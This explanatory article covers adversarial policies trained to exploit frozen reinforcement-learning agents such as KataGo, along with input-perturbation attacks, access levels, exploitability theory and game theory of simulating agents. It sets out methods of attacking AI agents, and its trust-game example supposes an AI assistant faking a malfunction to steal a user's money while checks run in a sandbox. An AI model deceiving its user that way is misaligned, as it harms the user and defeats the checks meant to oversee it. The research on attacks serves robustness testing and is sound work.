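# Adversarial policies trained against frozen reinforcement-learning agents

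## Frozen agents and the opponents trained to beat them

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that is trained to beat one particular AI agent. It wins by provoking the agent's mistakes rather than by playing well. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained one for a simulated contest in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. Their blocker falls to the ground and never stands up, yet it wins 86% of the contests, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

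The runner could not adjust because its training had ended before the contest began, so a tactic that worked against it once would work again.

### Training an agent, then freezing it

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes an agent that "practises" in an environment, receives positive or negative rewards according to the effects of its actions, and has its parameters updated to improve the outcome. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and returns either an action or a set of probabilities from which the agent draws one. Here the policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the network's weights. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, the policy takes in radar data and flight-plan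 updates and outputs a recommended clearance, and a human controller decides whether to issue it to the pilot.

In a two-player game, the agents' actions together determine what happens next, and each agent collects its own reward. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in Go. Driving is not zero-sum, because two cars that collide both lose. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving, so a loss there would not prove that the policy was bad.

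Developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which the agent plays against itself or its own earlier versions. This gives the agent an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training runs don't have this guarantee. The agent also plays mostly against opponents that resemble itself, so it never faces a great many strange ways of playing.

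After training, developers test the policy and usually freeze it. Gleave and colleagues describe this as standard practice in safety-critical systems, because further learning could introduce faults that the tests did not cover. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that medical devices using machine learning on the US market were also "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows a limited exception, under which a manufacturer sets out in advance how a device may change.

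Freezing has a side effect that helps an attacker. Call the frozen agent the victim and the opponent trained to beat it the adversary. Write $s$ for the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary's action and $a_\nu$ for the victim's. The rules of the game, $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, give the odds of each possible next state. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the victim's action is only a draw from known or unknown odds, and the attacker can fold that draw into the rules:

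$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Because the victim is frozen, only the adversary's actions are left to choose. The two-player game becomes a single-agent problem with the victim as part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it. The adversary plays the victim and receives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw, and the training algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights. The attacker doesn't need to understand the victim. If the victim kept learning, a strategy that once beat it might stop working.

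### What an attacker can reach

The attacker with the least access has only game records, such as those kept by online Go servers. These show what the victim did in the positions that arose, and the attacker must guess how it would play in others. A player can still learn an attack from records. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by studying the games of an adversary trained against it. Those records were far more useful than a sample of KataGo's ordinary games would have been, because the adversary had already found a winning attack during training.

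An attacker who can play against the victim has black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees how the victim responds to moves but not how it chooses its responses. A public game server gives everyone this access. For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five, its agent for the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had known its earlier one-against-one bot could be exploited with clever strategies, and it invited the public to find out how exploitable the new one was. The earlier bot had beaten several professionals, but visitors to a tournament then found many simple tricks that worked on it, as Irpan (2019) recalled in a blog post. OpenAI Five held up better, winning 7,215 competitive games and losing 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Ten of the losses were to a single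 team.

A black-box attacker needs to play many games, and Gleave and colleagues assumed that the supply was unlimited. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) object in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* that experience is often costly or capped, as it generally is when the developer controls the interface others use to access the system.

Once an attacker has a copy of the program, no operator can limit how many games they play against it. Wang and colleagues use the term gray-box access for an attacker who can run the victim's network on any input and read the output, but cannot read the weights. Anyone who buys or downloads a Go program has at least this much access. Unlike black-box access, it lets the attacker test positions that have not arisen in a game. Wang and colleagues used this in their adversary's search, the procedure by which a Go program looks ahead before it moves. In self-play,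 a program searches as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Their adversary instead runs the victim's network at the victim's turns, so it plans against the replies that this victim is likely to make. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers started the adversary from random weights instead of copying them.

White-box access adds the weights and the network's internal activity. Outsiders get it when a developer publishes a model in full; the developer's own engineers have it all along. Casper and colleagues measured what it is worth in a simulated football game. They trained 20 victims, and against them they trained adversaries of four types for 50 million time steps each:

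- a black-box adversary, which saw only the game;
- one that also saw the victim's action probabilities and its running estimate of its prospects;
- one that saw the activity in the last layer of the victim's network;
- one that saw all of this.

All three informed adversaries did better than the black-box one. The two that read the victim's internal activity did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million, and they were also stronger by the end of training. The adversary that had only the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its prospects gained less than those two, even though that estimate might seem the most useful information, since in a zero-sum game the adversary's own prospects are roughly the same number with the sign reversed. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this adversary had only gray-box access, because it read only the victim's outputs.

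The tenfold saving comes from one game. The researchers also penalised randomness in the second half of the victims' training to make their play more predictable, which may have made the victims easier to read. Casper and colleagues regard white-box attacks mainly as a tool for defenders, who can use them to find flaws before release, while most outsiders cannot.

### Legal moves and tampered inputs

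Earlier attacks on trained agents took a different route. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, worked with agents that played four Atari video games from the screen image, and they altered the image on its way to the network. Their method starts from the action that the network prefers. It computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would do more to weaken that preference, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

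$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the network's weighting of the actions, and $J$ a measure of how far the network's output departs from its preferred action. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. In Pong, a variant that alters a few pixels by a lot drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Computing the change requires the victim's weights, but attackers without them could compute it on another agent trained for the same game and use it on the victim, usually with less effect. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a survey and benchmark of such attacks, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration and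 lists later refinements.

All of this assumes that someone can intercept what passes between the environment and the agent's network. An adversarial policy doesn't need that access. Under the rule set out in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker influences the victim only through its own actions and cannot modify the victim's observations, actions, rewards or internal mechanisms, so everything the victim observes is really in the environment.

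In most real settings, an attacker is more likely to be able to influence an agent's observations by acting in the shared environment than by altering them directly. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what its camera records by moving, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. In a financial market, an attacker can send orders that appear in the data a trading program reads, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. The distinction is not always sharp, since Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might confuse a car's lane-following by painting the road.

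Go shows why restricting an attacker to legal moves also makes the test more informative. Lan and colleagues (2022) added two carefully chosen moves to a board, which caused KataGo to play badly when it used little search. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record implies that KataGo chose a poor move on its previous turn, which it would not have done. Besides, an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could simply make it resign.

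The difference also matters for defence. Encrypting the link between camera and computer would stop someone from altering the image in transit, but it would not protect against an opposing robot that lies on the ground, because the image of that robot is real.

### Telling an exploit from a better player

Engadget called the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times "presumably fantastic". The team may have been that good, or it may have found a trick and repeated it. The number of wins doesn't show which, and the same is true for any trained adversary. For example, someone could "attack" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search more deeply, and the copy would win without exposing any particular flaw.

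Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity. Strength in a game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, so players can be ranked. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception because its three options form a cycle. An exploit produces a similar cycle, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. A generally stronger player would beat the ordinary players too, so if the adversary loses to them, its success against the victim must come from something specific to the victim.

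KataGo plays better than human professionals, their Go adversaries beat KataGo, and a novice on the research team beat the adversaries. The stronger of the two adversaries also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The comparison is slightly flawed because the adversary planned its moves as though its human opponents were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much. Gleave and colleagues found a similar cycle using a copy of the running robot that could not see its opponent's position. The copy did worse than the original against a normal blocker but beat the adversary in 99% of contests.

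Theory had led people to expect otherwise of strong play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at that level of skill. The middle is very wide. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies by showing that players can use their early moves as a code to identify each other's strategies, then win or lose according to any chosen table of results. Nobody would play such strategies in earnest, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to die out towards the tip, near perfect play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in records of games from two online chess servers and found the same shape.

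KataGo is probably much further from optimal play than its results against people suggest, since a novice-level program can beat it. Optimal play in Go is too hard to compute, so KataGo must have weaknesses, and beating every human shows only that humans had not found them.

The test is better at confirming exploits than at ruling them out. A Go expert who learns the exploit against KataGo will still beat amateurs by ordinary means, so the results form no circle even though the exploit is the same. Some researchers do not require a circle. Casper and colleagues count any policy as adversarial if it is effective at making another fail, so a football adversary that had simply become good at football would qualify.

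KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a sparring partner and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaws before they did. Access to the program was evidently not enough to expose the flaws, and it took a training run aimed at the program to do so. In other games, letting an opponent see a move in advance is itself the harm. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random with equal odds has no habit to exploit, but loses every round to someone who sees each throw in time to answer it. Whether a developer gains anything by keeping a policy private depends on whether access to it typically creates a weakness, reveals one that was already there, or only makes it easier to find.

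## How much a fixed policy can lose in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, a frozen policy and the rules of the game determine the worst average result that any opponent can inflict on that policy. As long as an attacker cannot foresee the policy's random choices, better access to the policy doesn't make this worst case worse, but only helps the attacker get close to it sooner.

### The victim as part of the environment

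Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game, a standard model of a contest that unfolds in steps:

$$M = \big(S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big)$$

$S$ is the set of states, which for two simulated robots would include the position and speed of every joint. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions available to the adversary and the victim. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the two players' rewards. Each reward depends on the current state, both actions and the next state.

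Freezing the victim folds its policy into the transition odds, which become the $T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha)$ given earlier. The adversary's reward absorbs the victim's policy in the same way:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

What remains is $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, a one-player problem known as a Markov decision process. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises the expected value of

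$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)$$

where the discount $\gamma$, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less.

A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. The attacker therefore never needs to randomise, even in a game like rock-paper-scissors where a good player must. The problem also stays the same throughout the attacker's training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, gives this as the reason a compact network was enough for the opponents trained to exploit that agent.

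When the adversary cannot see the whole state, there is still only one player to optimise, but that player has to infer the hidden part from what the victim does. In poker, the hidden part is the victim's cards. Several of the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked carry a memory from one step to the next, which is also part of the state and hidden from the adversary.

If the attacker knew $T_\alpha$ and the game were small, the attacker could work backwards from the final states to calculate the best action in each earlier one, without any learning. But $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's policy, so an attacker who knows the rules perfectly but has only black-box access to the victim has to learn by trial. Gray-box access removes this obstacle, but a game as large as Go has far too many states to look up, so the attacker still has to learn.

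### Exploitability

Write $v_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ for the victim's average result when the two policies meet. The value of the game to the victim's side is the best result that a policy can guarantee against every opponent:

$$v^*_\nu = \max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} v_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

A policy that achieves this maximum is a minimax policy. The exploitability of any other policy is the amount by which its worst case falls short:

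$$\delta(\pi_\nu) = v^*_\nu - \min_{\pi_\alpha} v_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

The opponent that attains the minimum is a best response to the victim. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) applies the measure to a pair of policies by adding the two players' shortfalls and dividing by two. If the sum is zero, the pair is in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by switching policy alone. The sum is convenient because the game's value to one player is the negative of its value to the other, so the two values cancel.

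In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw, the value of the game is zero. Suppose the victim plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30% of the time, and so scores 0.1 a game on average. Always playing rock scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Any mixture of throws scores a weighted average of these three figures, so the most any opponent can average against this victim is 0.1 a game, which is the victim's exploitability.

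Results against strong opponents can hide this kind of weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a minimax player chooses each move with equal probability, so it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. Timbers and colleagues saw the same effect in a small poker game, where a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak agent.

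A minimax policy has zero exploitability. Its owner can publish its probabilities and lose nothing, provided that each random choice stays unpredictable.

In Go both players see the whole board, and the best play doesn't need randomness. If the rules prevent endless repetition and the scoring rules out ties, every game ends in a win for one side. One can then, in principle, work backwards from the final positions, marking a position as won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the other player. Working back to the empty board gives one colour a deterministic strategy that always wins, even against an opponent who has read it in advance. No known program plays this strategy, and calculating it is out of reach because Go has about $10^{170}$ decision points, by the count that Timbers and colleagues cite.

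By the same reasoning, exploitability is a coarse measure for Go. A deterministic program playing the colour that wins under perfect play either beats every opponent or loses every game to at least one.

### The size of a weakness and the cost of finding it

How much a policy can lose does not show how hard its weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with two chess players, one who is strong but loses to a single clever line of play and one who always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so they are equally exploitable, yet nobody would call them equally good. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also looking at how much training an attacker needs before the exploit appears. Wang and colleagues likewise tracked how much compute their adversaries used alongside their win rates.

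In rock-paper-scissors one can calculate the cost. A black-box attacker suspects that the victim favours rock and counts its throws. If the victim were unbiased, rock would make up a third of them, and after $n$ throws the observed share would typically stray from a third by about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

At $n = 200$ this standard error is 0.033, so the gap of 0.067 between 0.4 and a third is two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a deviation seriously. The attacker therefore needs roughly 200 observed moves, and even then the count will pass the threshold only about half the time. For a four in five chance, the attacker needs about 400 moves.

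The number of moves an attacker must observe rises steeply as the victim's bias shrinks. A victim that plays 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 loses 0.01 a game to constant paper, a tenth of the previous victim's loss, but because the gap between its probabilities is also a tenth as wide, the attacker needs a hundred times as many moves to detect it, about 20,000. A gray-box attacker can read the three probabilities off the network's output in a single query, whatever the size of the bias. Hiding the probabilities therefore delays the attacker but doesn't remove the weakness. It may not even cause a delay, since an attacker who guesses paper earns 0.1 a game against the previous victim from the start, and loses nothing on average if the victim turns out to be unbiased.

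In longer games, most of the difficulty is in finding a whole sequence of moves that works, because a reward that comes only at the end of the game gives no credit for getting halfway. If the exploit takes 20 exact moves with ten options at each, random play will find it on average once in $10^{20}$ games. Learning is feasible only if the game offers some partial success, or if the attacker can practise on weaker versions of the victim first.

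### What a trained adversary can prove

Whatever a particular adversary takes from the victim, a best response would take at least as much. For any adversary $\hat\pi_\alpha$,

$$v^*_\nu - v_\nu(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \;\le\; \delta(\pi_\nu)$$

so a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. It shows that the weakness is at least this large. The true figure could be much higher.

The left-hand side also contains the value of the game, which is unknown for the robot contests, so the fallen blocker's 86% could in theory be what an excellent blocker would manage against a perfect runner. The result does establish that the runner and the ordinary blocker, which had trained together, were not in equilibrium, because in equilibrium no other blocker could have improved on the ordinary one's 47%. Their combined shortfall from equilibrium play is therefore at least 39 percentage points.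 The win rates alone don't show how much of that shortfall is due to each policy, although the blinded runner's success against the same adversary suggests that much of it is due to the original runner.

Measuring how loose the bound can be requires victims whose true exploitability is known. Calculating exploitability exactly means going through every decision point in the game. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The calculation is easy in toy poker games, where *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports an agent's winnings as a fraction of the best response's. For larger games, researchers can use bots so simple that their losses can be calculated with a formula.

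Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against fixed bots in a version of hold'em with a restricted set of bets. One bot always calls, so it matches every bet and never raises or folds. A best response wins 2.33 big blinds a game from it (the big blind is the standard opening bet), and the trained attacker won 1.61, or 69% of that. An older method, which looks a short way ahead using a rule of thumb written for poker, won 99%, because the rule of thumb assumes an opponent that always calls. Against a bot that acts at random, the trained attacker won 99% of what a best response would, and the older method won 65%.

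We can conclude even less from a failed attack. In chess, the same team trained attackers against successive versions of an agent built on the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The attack succeeded on a version that had trained for 50,000 batches of data and failed on every version from 100,000 onwards. Those later versions were still weak. Even with search, the fully trained agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5 of its strength settings, so opponents that could beat it plainly existed. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker failed because it started from random weights and never won a game, which left it nothing to learn from.

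A failure like this shows that one method, with one budget and one starting point, did not find an exploit. It is stronger evidence of robustness if the same method has already found known weaknesses in similar agents, but it never gives an upper bound on the losses another attacker might cause.

### Why self-play falls short

Self-play is supposed to remove weaknesses by making each new version of an agent beat the last. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this assumes transitivity: an agent that beats the latest version must also beat all the earlier ones. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part, in which the result depends only on the difference between two skill ratings, and a cyclic part, in which wins against some agents are always balanced by losses to others.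 Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) also places real games on a spectrum between the two.

Their example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and $\mathbf{v}$ scores

$$\phi(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

against $\mathbf{w}$. The best reply to any point on the rim is the point a quarter turn clockwise from it. Self-play therefore walks around the rim. The second agent beats the first, the third beats the second but only ties with the first, and the fourth beats the third and loses to the first. The fifth agent *is* the first. Each step was a real improvement over the previous agent, and four of them have achieved nothing.

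The classical convergence theorems get around this by averaging. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, but their current strategies may not. If rock-paper-scissors training keeps cycling through the three throws, the average policy plays each a third of the time and can't be exploited. The policy at the moment training stops is still a single throw, which loses every game to the throw that beats it.

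Other learning rules show the same gap. Multiplicative weights, a popular rule, shifts probability towards actions that have done well. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) recounts a 2018 finding by Bailey and Piliouras that when two players use this rule, their strategies drift away from an equilibrium that mixes all their actions and towards the edge of the strategy space, even though their average strategies converge. This matters for frozen agents because deep reinforcement learning keeps the last network, not an average over training, as Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP*.

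Averaging the networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour, so a developer who wants the average strategy has to store it another way. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained two networks per player. One learned a best response to the other players by reinforcement learning, and the other learned to imitate the first network's whole history of play. In a small poker game, the method came close to equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

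More recent work tries to make the last policy converge, often by penalising it for moving away from a reference policy, which damps the circling. Savcı compares the possible references: a fixed one leaves the policy slightly off equilibrium, but a snapshot updated at intervals avoids this. DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego, uses such a snapshot. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* that, under a different update rule, the last strategy converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate if that equilibrium is unique. Their theorem covers games that fit in a table of payoffs, a much simpler setting than a neural network playing Go.

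Cycling is not the only reason trained policies are exploitable, though. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Deep-learning methods built on fictitious play and two other game-theoretic schemes did no better than the simpler, generic policy-gradient methods they were meant to replace. Convergence guarantees evidently don't fully hold once a neural network has to approximate each step.

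A need for randomness doesn't explain why Go agents can be exploited, either. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the proof that self-play converges applies to zero-sum games with no hidden information, such as Go. In a real training run, though, self-play doesn't correct a blunder that the agent would make only in positions its copies never reach. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have already found the easy exploits and made the agent immune to them, so the remaining weaknesses are the kind that self-play is bad at finding.

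Because training adjusts the weights in small steps, self-play can also get stuck in a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either policy but a completely different policy would beat one of them badly. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work even then, because the adversary starts from random weights, probably far from any policy the victim trained against.

### The argument that cycles fade with skill

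Despite these problems, self-play had produced agents that beat the best humans, and Czarnecki and colleagues offered an explanation. They argue that a game worth playing must reward practice, so that experienced players reliably beat beginners, and must allow several viable styles, each good against some and bad against others. At the highest level, they argue, style matters less and skill decides the result. Games designed for theorists can behave differently. In Blotto, where players divide an army among battlefields, stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies.

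In their simplest model, a game's strategies form layers, where every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. An agent provably keeps moving up the layers if it trains against a population of opponents at least as large as its current layer (or as the largest layer, if it starts below that). Since the layers contain fewer strategies towards the top, a stronger agent needs fewer training partners. An agent that starts high up, because it searches ahead or has learned from human games, may need very few, which would explain why self-play was enough for Go.

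To test how population size affects training, researchers built about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same players. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost every real game.

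The layered model predicts that any agent that beats a superhuman program must be in the same layer or a higher one, and so must also beat every player in lower layers, including beginners. Wang and colleagues took the argument to imply that contests involving a program like KataGo should be mostly transitive, but their novice-level adversaries contradict that.

The formal results do not rule out such adversaries. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't fall into clean layers, and for those games they prove a weaker result. They sort strategies into clusters so that a higher cluster, mixed in the right proportions, at least breaks even against a lower one. A single member of the higher cluster can still lose to a weak strategy that other members would beat. A frozen victim is in this position because it can't switch to the other members' strategies.

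The experiments were also limited because, for most games, the players came from search programs of varying depth, none of which had trained to beat a particular opponent. The Go board was three by three, and even there the best players needed some variety of style. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the spinning-top shape in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, but these games cover only how the platform's players fare against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues had described the difficulty a year before the spinning-top paper. Someone who has only seen rock play paper will conclude that paper is better, and a strategy that looks beaten may always turn out to be part of a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

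Czarnecki and colleagues warned that cycles may be a much bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people. An algorithm trained only to beat a given opponent may settle on a very weak strategy that happens to beat it. As examples, they cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five and the agents that DeepMind trained to exploit AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, during AlphaStar's own training.

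## When an agent gains or loses by being simulated

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who knows an agent's policy can only make the agent worse off. Most dealings between people or companies are not zero-sum, and in these an agent may gain because others can check what it will do before they trust it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out when this happens. The paper uses "simulation" to mean running a copy of an agent to learn what it will do before choosing a reply.

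### The simulation game

Take any game in which two players each choose one action from a finite list without seeing the other's choice. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give player 1 an extra option, which is to pay a cost $c$, find out player 2's action $b$ and play a best response to it:

$$u_1(\text{simulate}, b) = \max_a u_1(a, b) - c$$

Player 2 gets whatever that response yields, and cannot tell whether player 1 has simulated.

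How much the extra option is worth depends on how predictable player 2 already is. If player 2 chooses each action $b$ with probability $\pi_2(b)$, the value of information of simulating is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(\pi_2) = \sum_b \pi_2(b) \max_a u_1(a, b) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b \pi_2(b)\, u_1(a, b)$$

The first term is player 1's average payoff when she sees each action before replying. The second is her best average payoff when she knows only the probabilities of those actions. If player 2 always does the same thing, the two terms are equal and simulation is worth nothing. In any equilibrium where player 1 simulates sometimes but not always, the value of information must equal $c$, because otherwise she would do better by always simulating or never simulating.

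Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox first. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

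| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so Alice walks out and neither earns anything. Adding the row doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by defecting.

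In the new equilibrium, Alice does equally well by trusting blindly or simulating, and Bobble does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Let $d$ be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice earns $25 - 125d$ on average by trusting blindly and $18 - 25d$ by simulating, and these are equal when $d = 0.07$. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. By defecting it earns 150, but only if Alice trusts blindly, so its two choices are equally good when she trusts blindly one time in six. The assistant therefore defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6. Alice averages $25 - 125 \times 0.07 = 16.25$ and Bobble 25, where both had zero before. A theft succeeds only when the assistant defects and Alice trusts blindly, which happens in about 1.2% of dealings.

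Alice doesn't simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper. She simulates with probability 5/6 because that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on the simulation cost $c$. The cost changes how often Bobble defects, which it does with probability $c/100$, where $c$ is in thousands of dollars. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice averages 23.75. Her gain disappears when the cost reaches $20,000.

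Simulation makes a better equilibrium available, but the players can still end up with the bad outcome. If Alice expects the assistant to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating isn't worth $7,000 to her and she walks out as before.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the example generalises to every game where, if player 2 could commit to its best single action, both players would do strictly better than in any existing equilibrium. Apart from some cases with ties, every such game gains a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

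### Games in which somebody loses

In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose player 1 can guarantee herself an average payoff of $v$ without simulating. She can still play that way when simulation is available, so she can still guarantee at least $v$. The two players' payoffs add up to zero, less whatever is deducted from hers for simulating, so player 2 gets at most $-v$. Go and the simulated robot contests are zero-sum, so an agent in them has nothing to gain from letting its opponent run a copy of it.

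An agent can lose a lot by being simulated. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. Player 2 pays a dollar if the numbers match and collects a dollar if they don't. With random picks, player 2 makes 80 cents a round on average, but against an opponent who can simulate player 2 for free, player 2 loses a dollar every round.

The simulator can also be the one who loses. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a commitment game, where the simulator's payoff comes first:

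| | Simulated player goes left | Simulated player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going left earns the simulated player one point more than going right, whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it therefore goes left and the simulator goes down, which earns the simulated player 1 and the simulator 2. If the simulator always simulates the other player before moving, going left still earns the simulated player 1, but going right makes "up" the simulator's best response and earns the simulated player 2. So the simulated player goes right, and the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The old equilibrium survives alongside the new one if simulation is free, but only the new one remains if somebody pays the simulator to simulate. The simulator would be better off if the other player knew that simulation was impossible.

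Simulation hurts both sides when their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which one of them puts the profit in an account with a four-letter password. The partner won't try to guess the password and steal the money, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if the partner can easily simulate the owner's choice of password, the partner can steal the money without risk. The owner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

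A simple rule for sorting games into these types is unlikely to exist. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for an arbitrary game, it is computationally hard even to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without simulation. The problem becomes easy if the payoffs have no special structure and the payoff deducted for simulating is small.

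### Known probabilities and known draws

The password example makes the strong assumption that simulation can predict the password even if its owner picks it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a weaker kind of simulation that reveals only the probability of each action an agent might take.

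A robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even against an opponent who learns its probabilities, but loses every game to one who learns the outcome of each random choice. If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, his overall odds are the same. But an opponent who learns only the chosen robot's probabilities now knows its throw, because Bob made the random choice before the opponent simulated the robot.

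How precisely a copy of a frozen network can predict an agent's actions depends on how the agent chooses them. Some agents always take the action their network rates highest, so a copy given the same input will choose the same action. Others use a random number generator to sample from the network's probabilities. A copy of such an agent reveals only how likely each action is, unless the attacker can also reproduce the generator's output.

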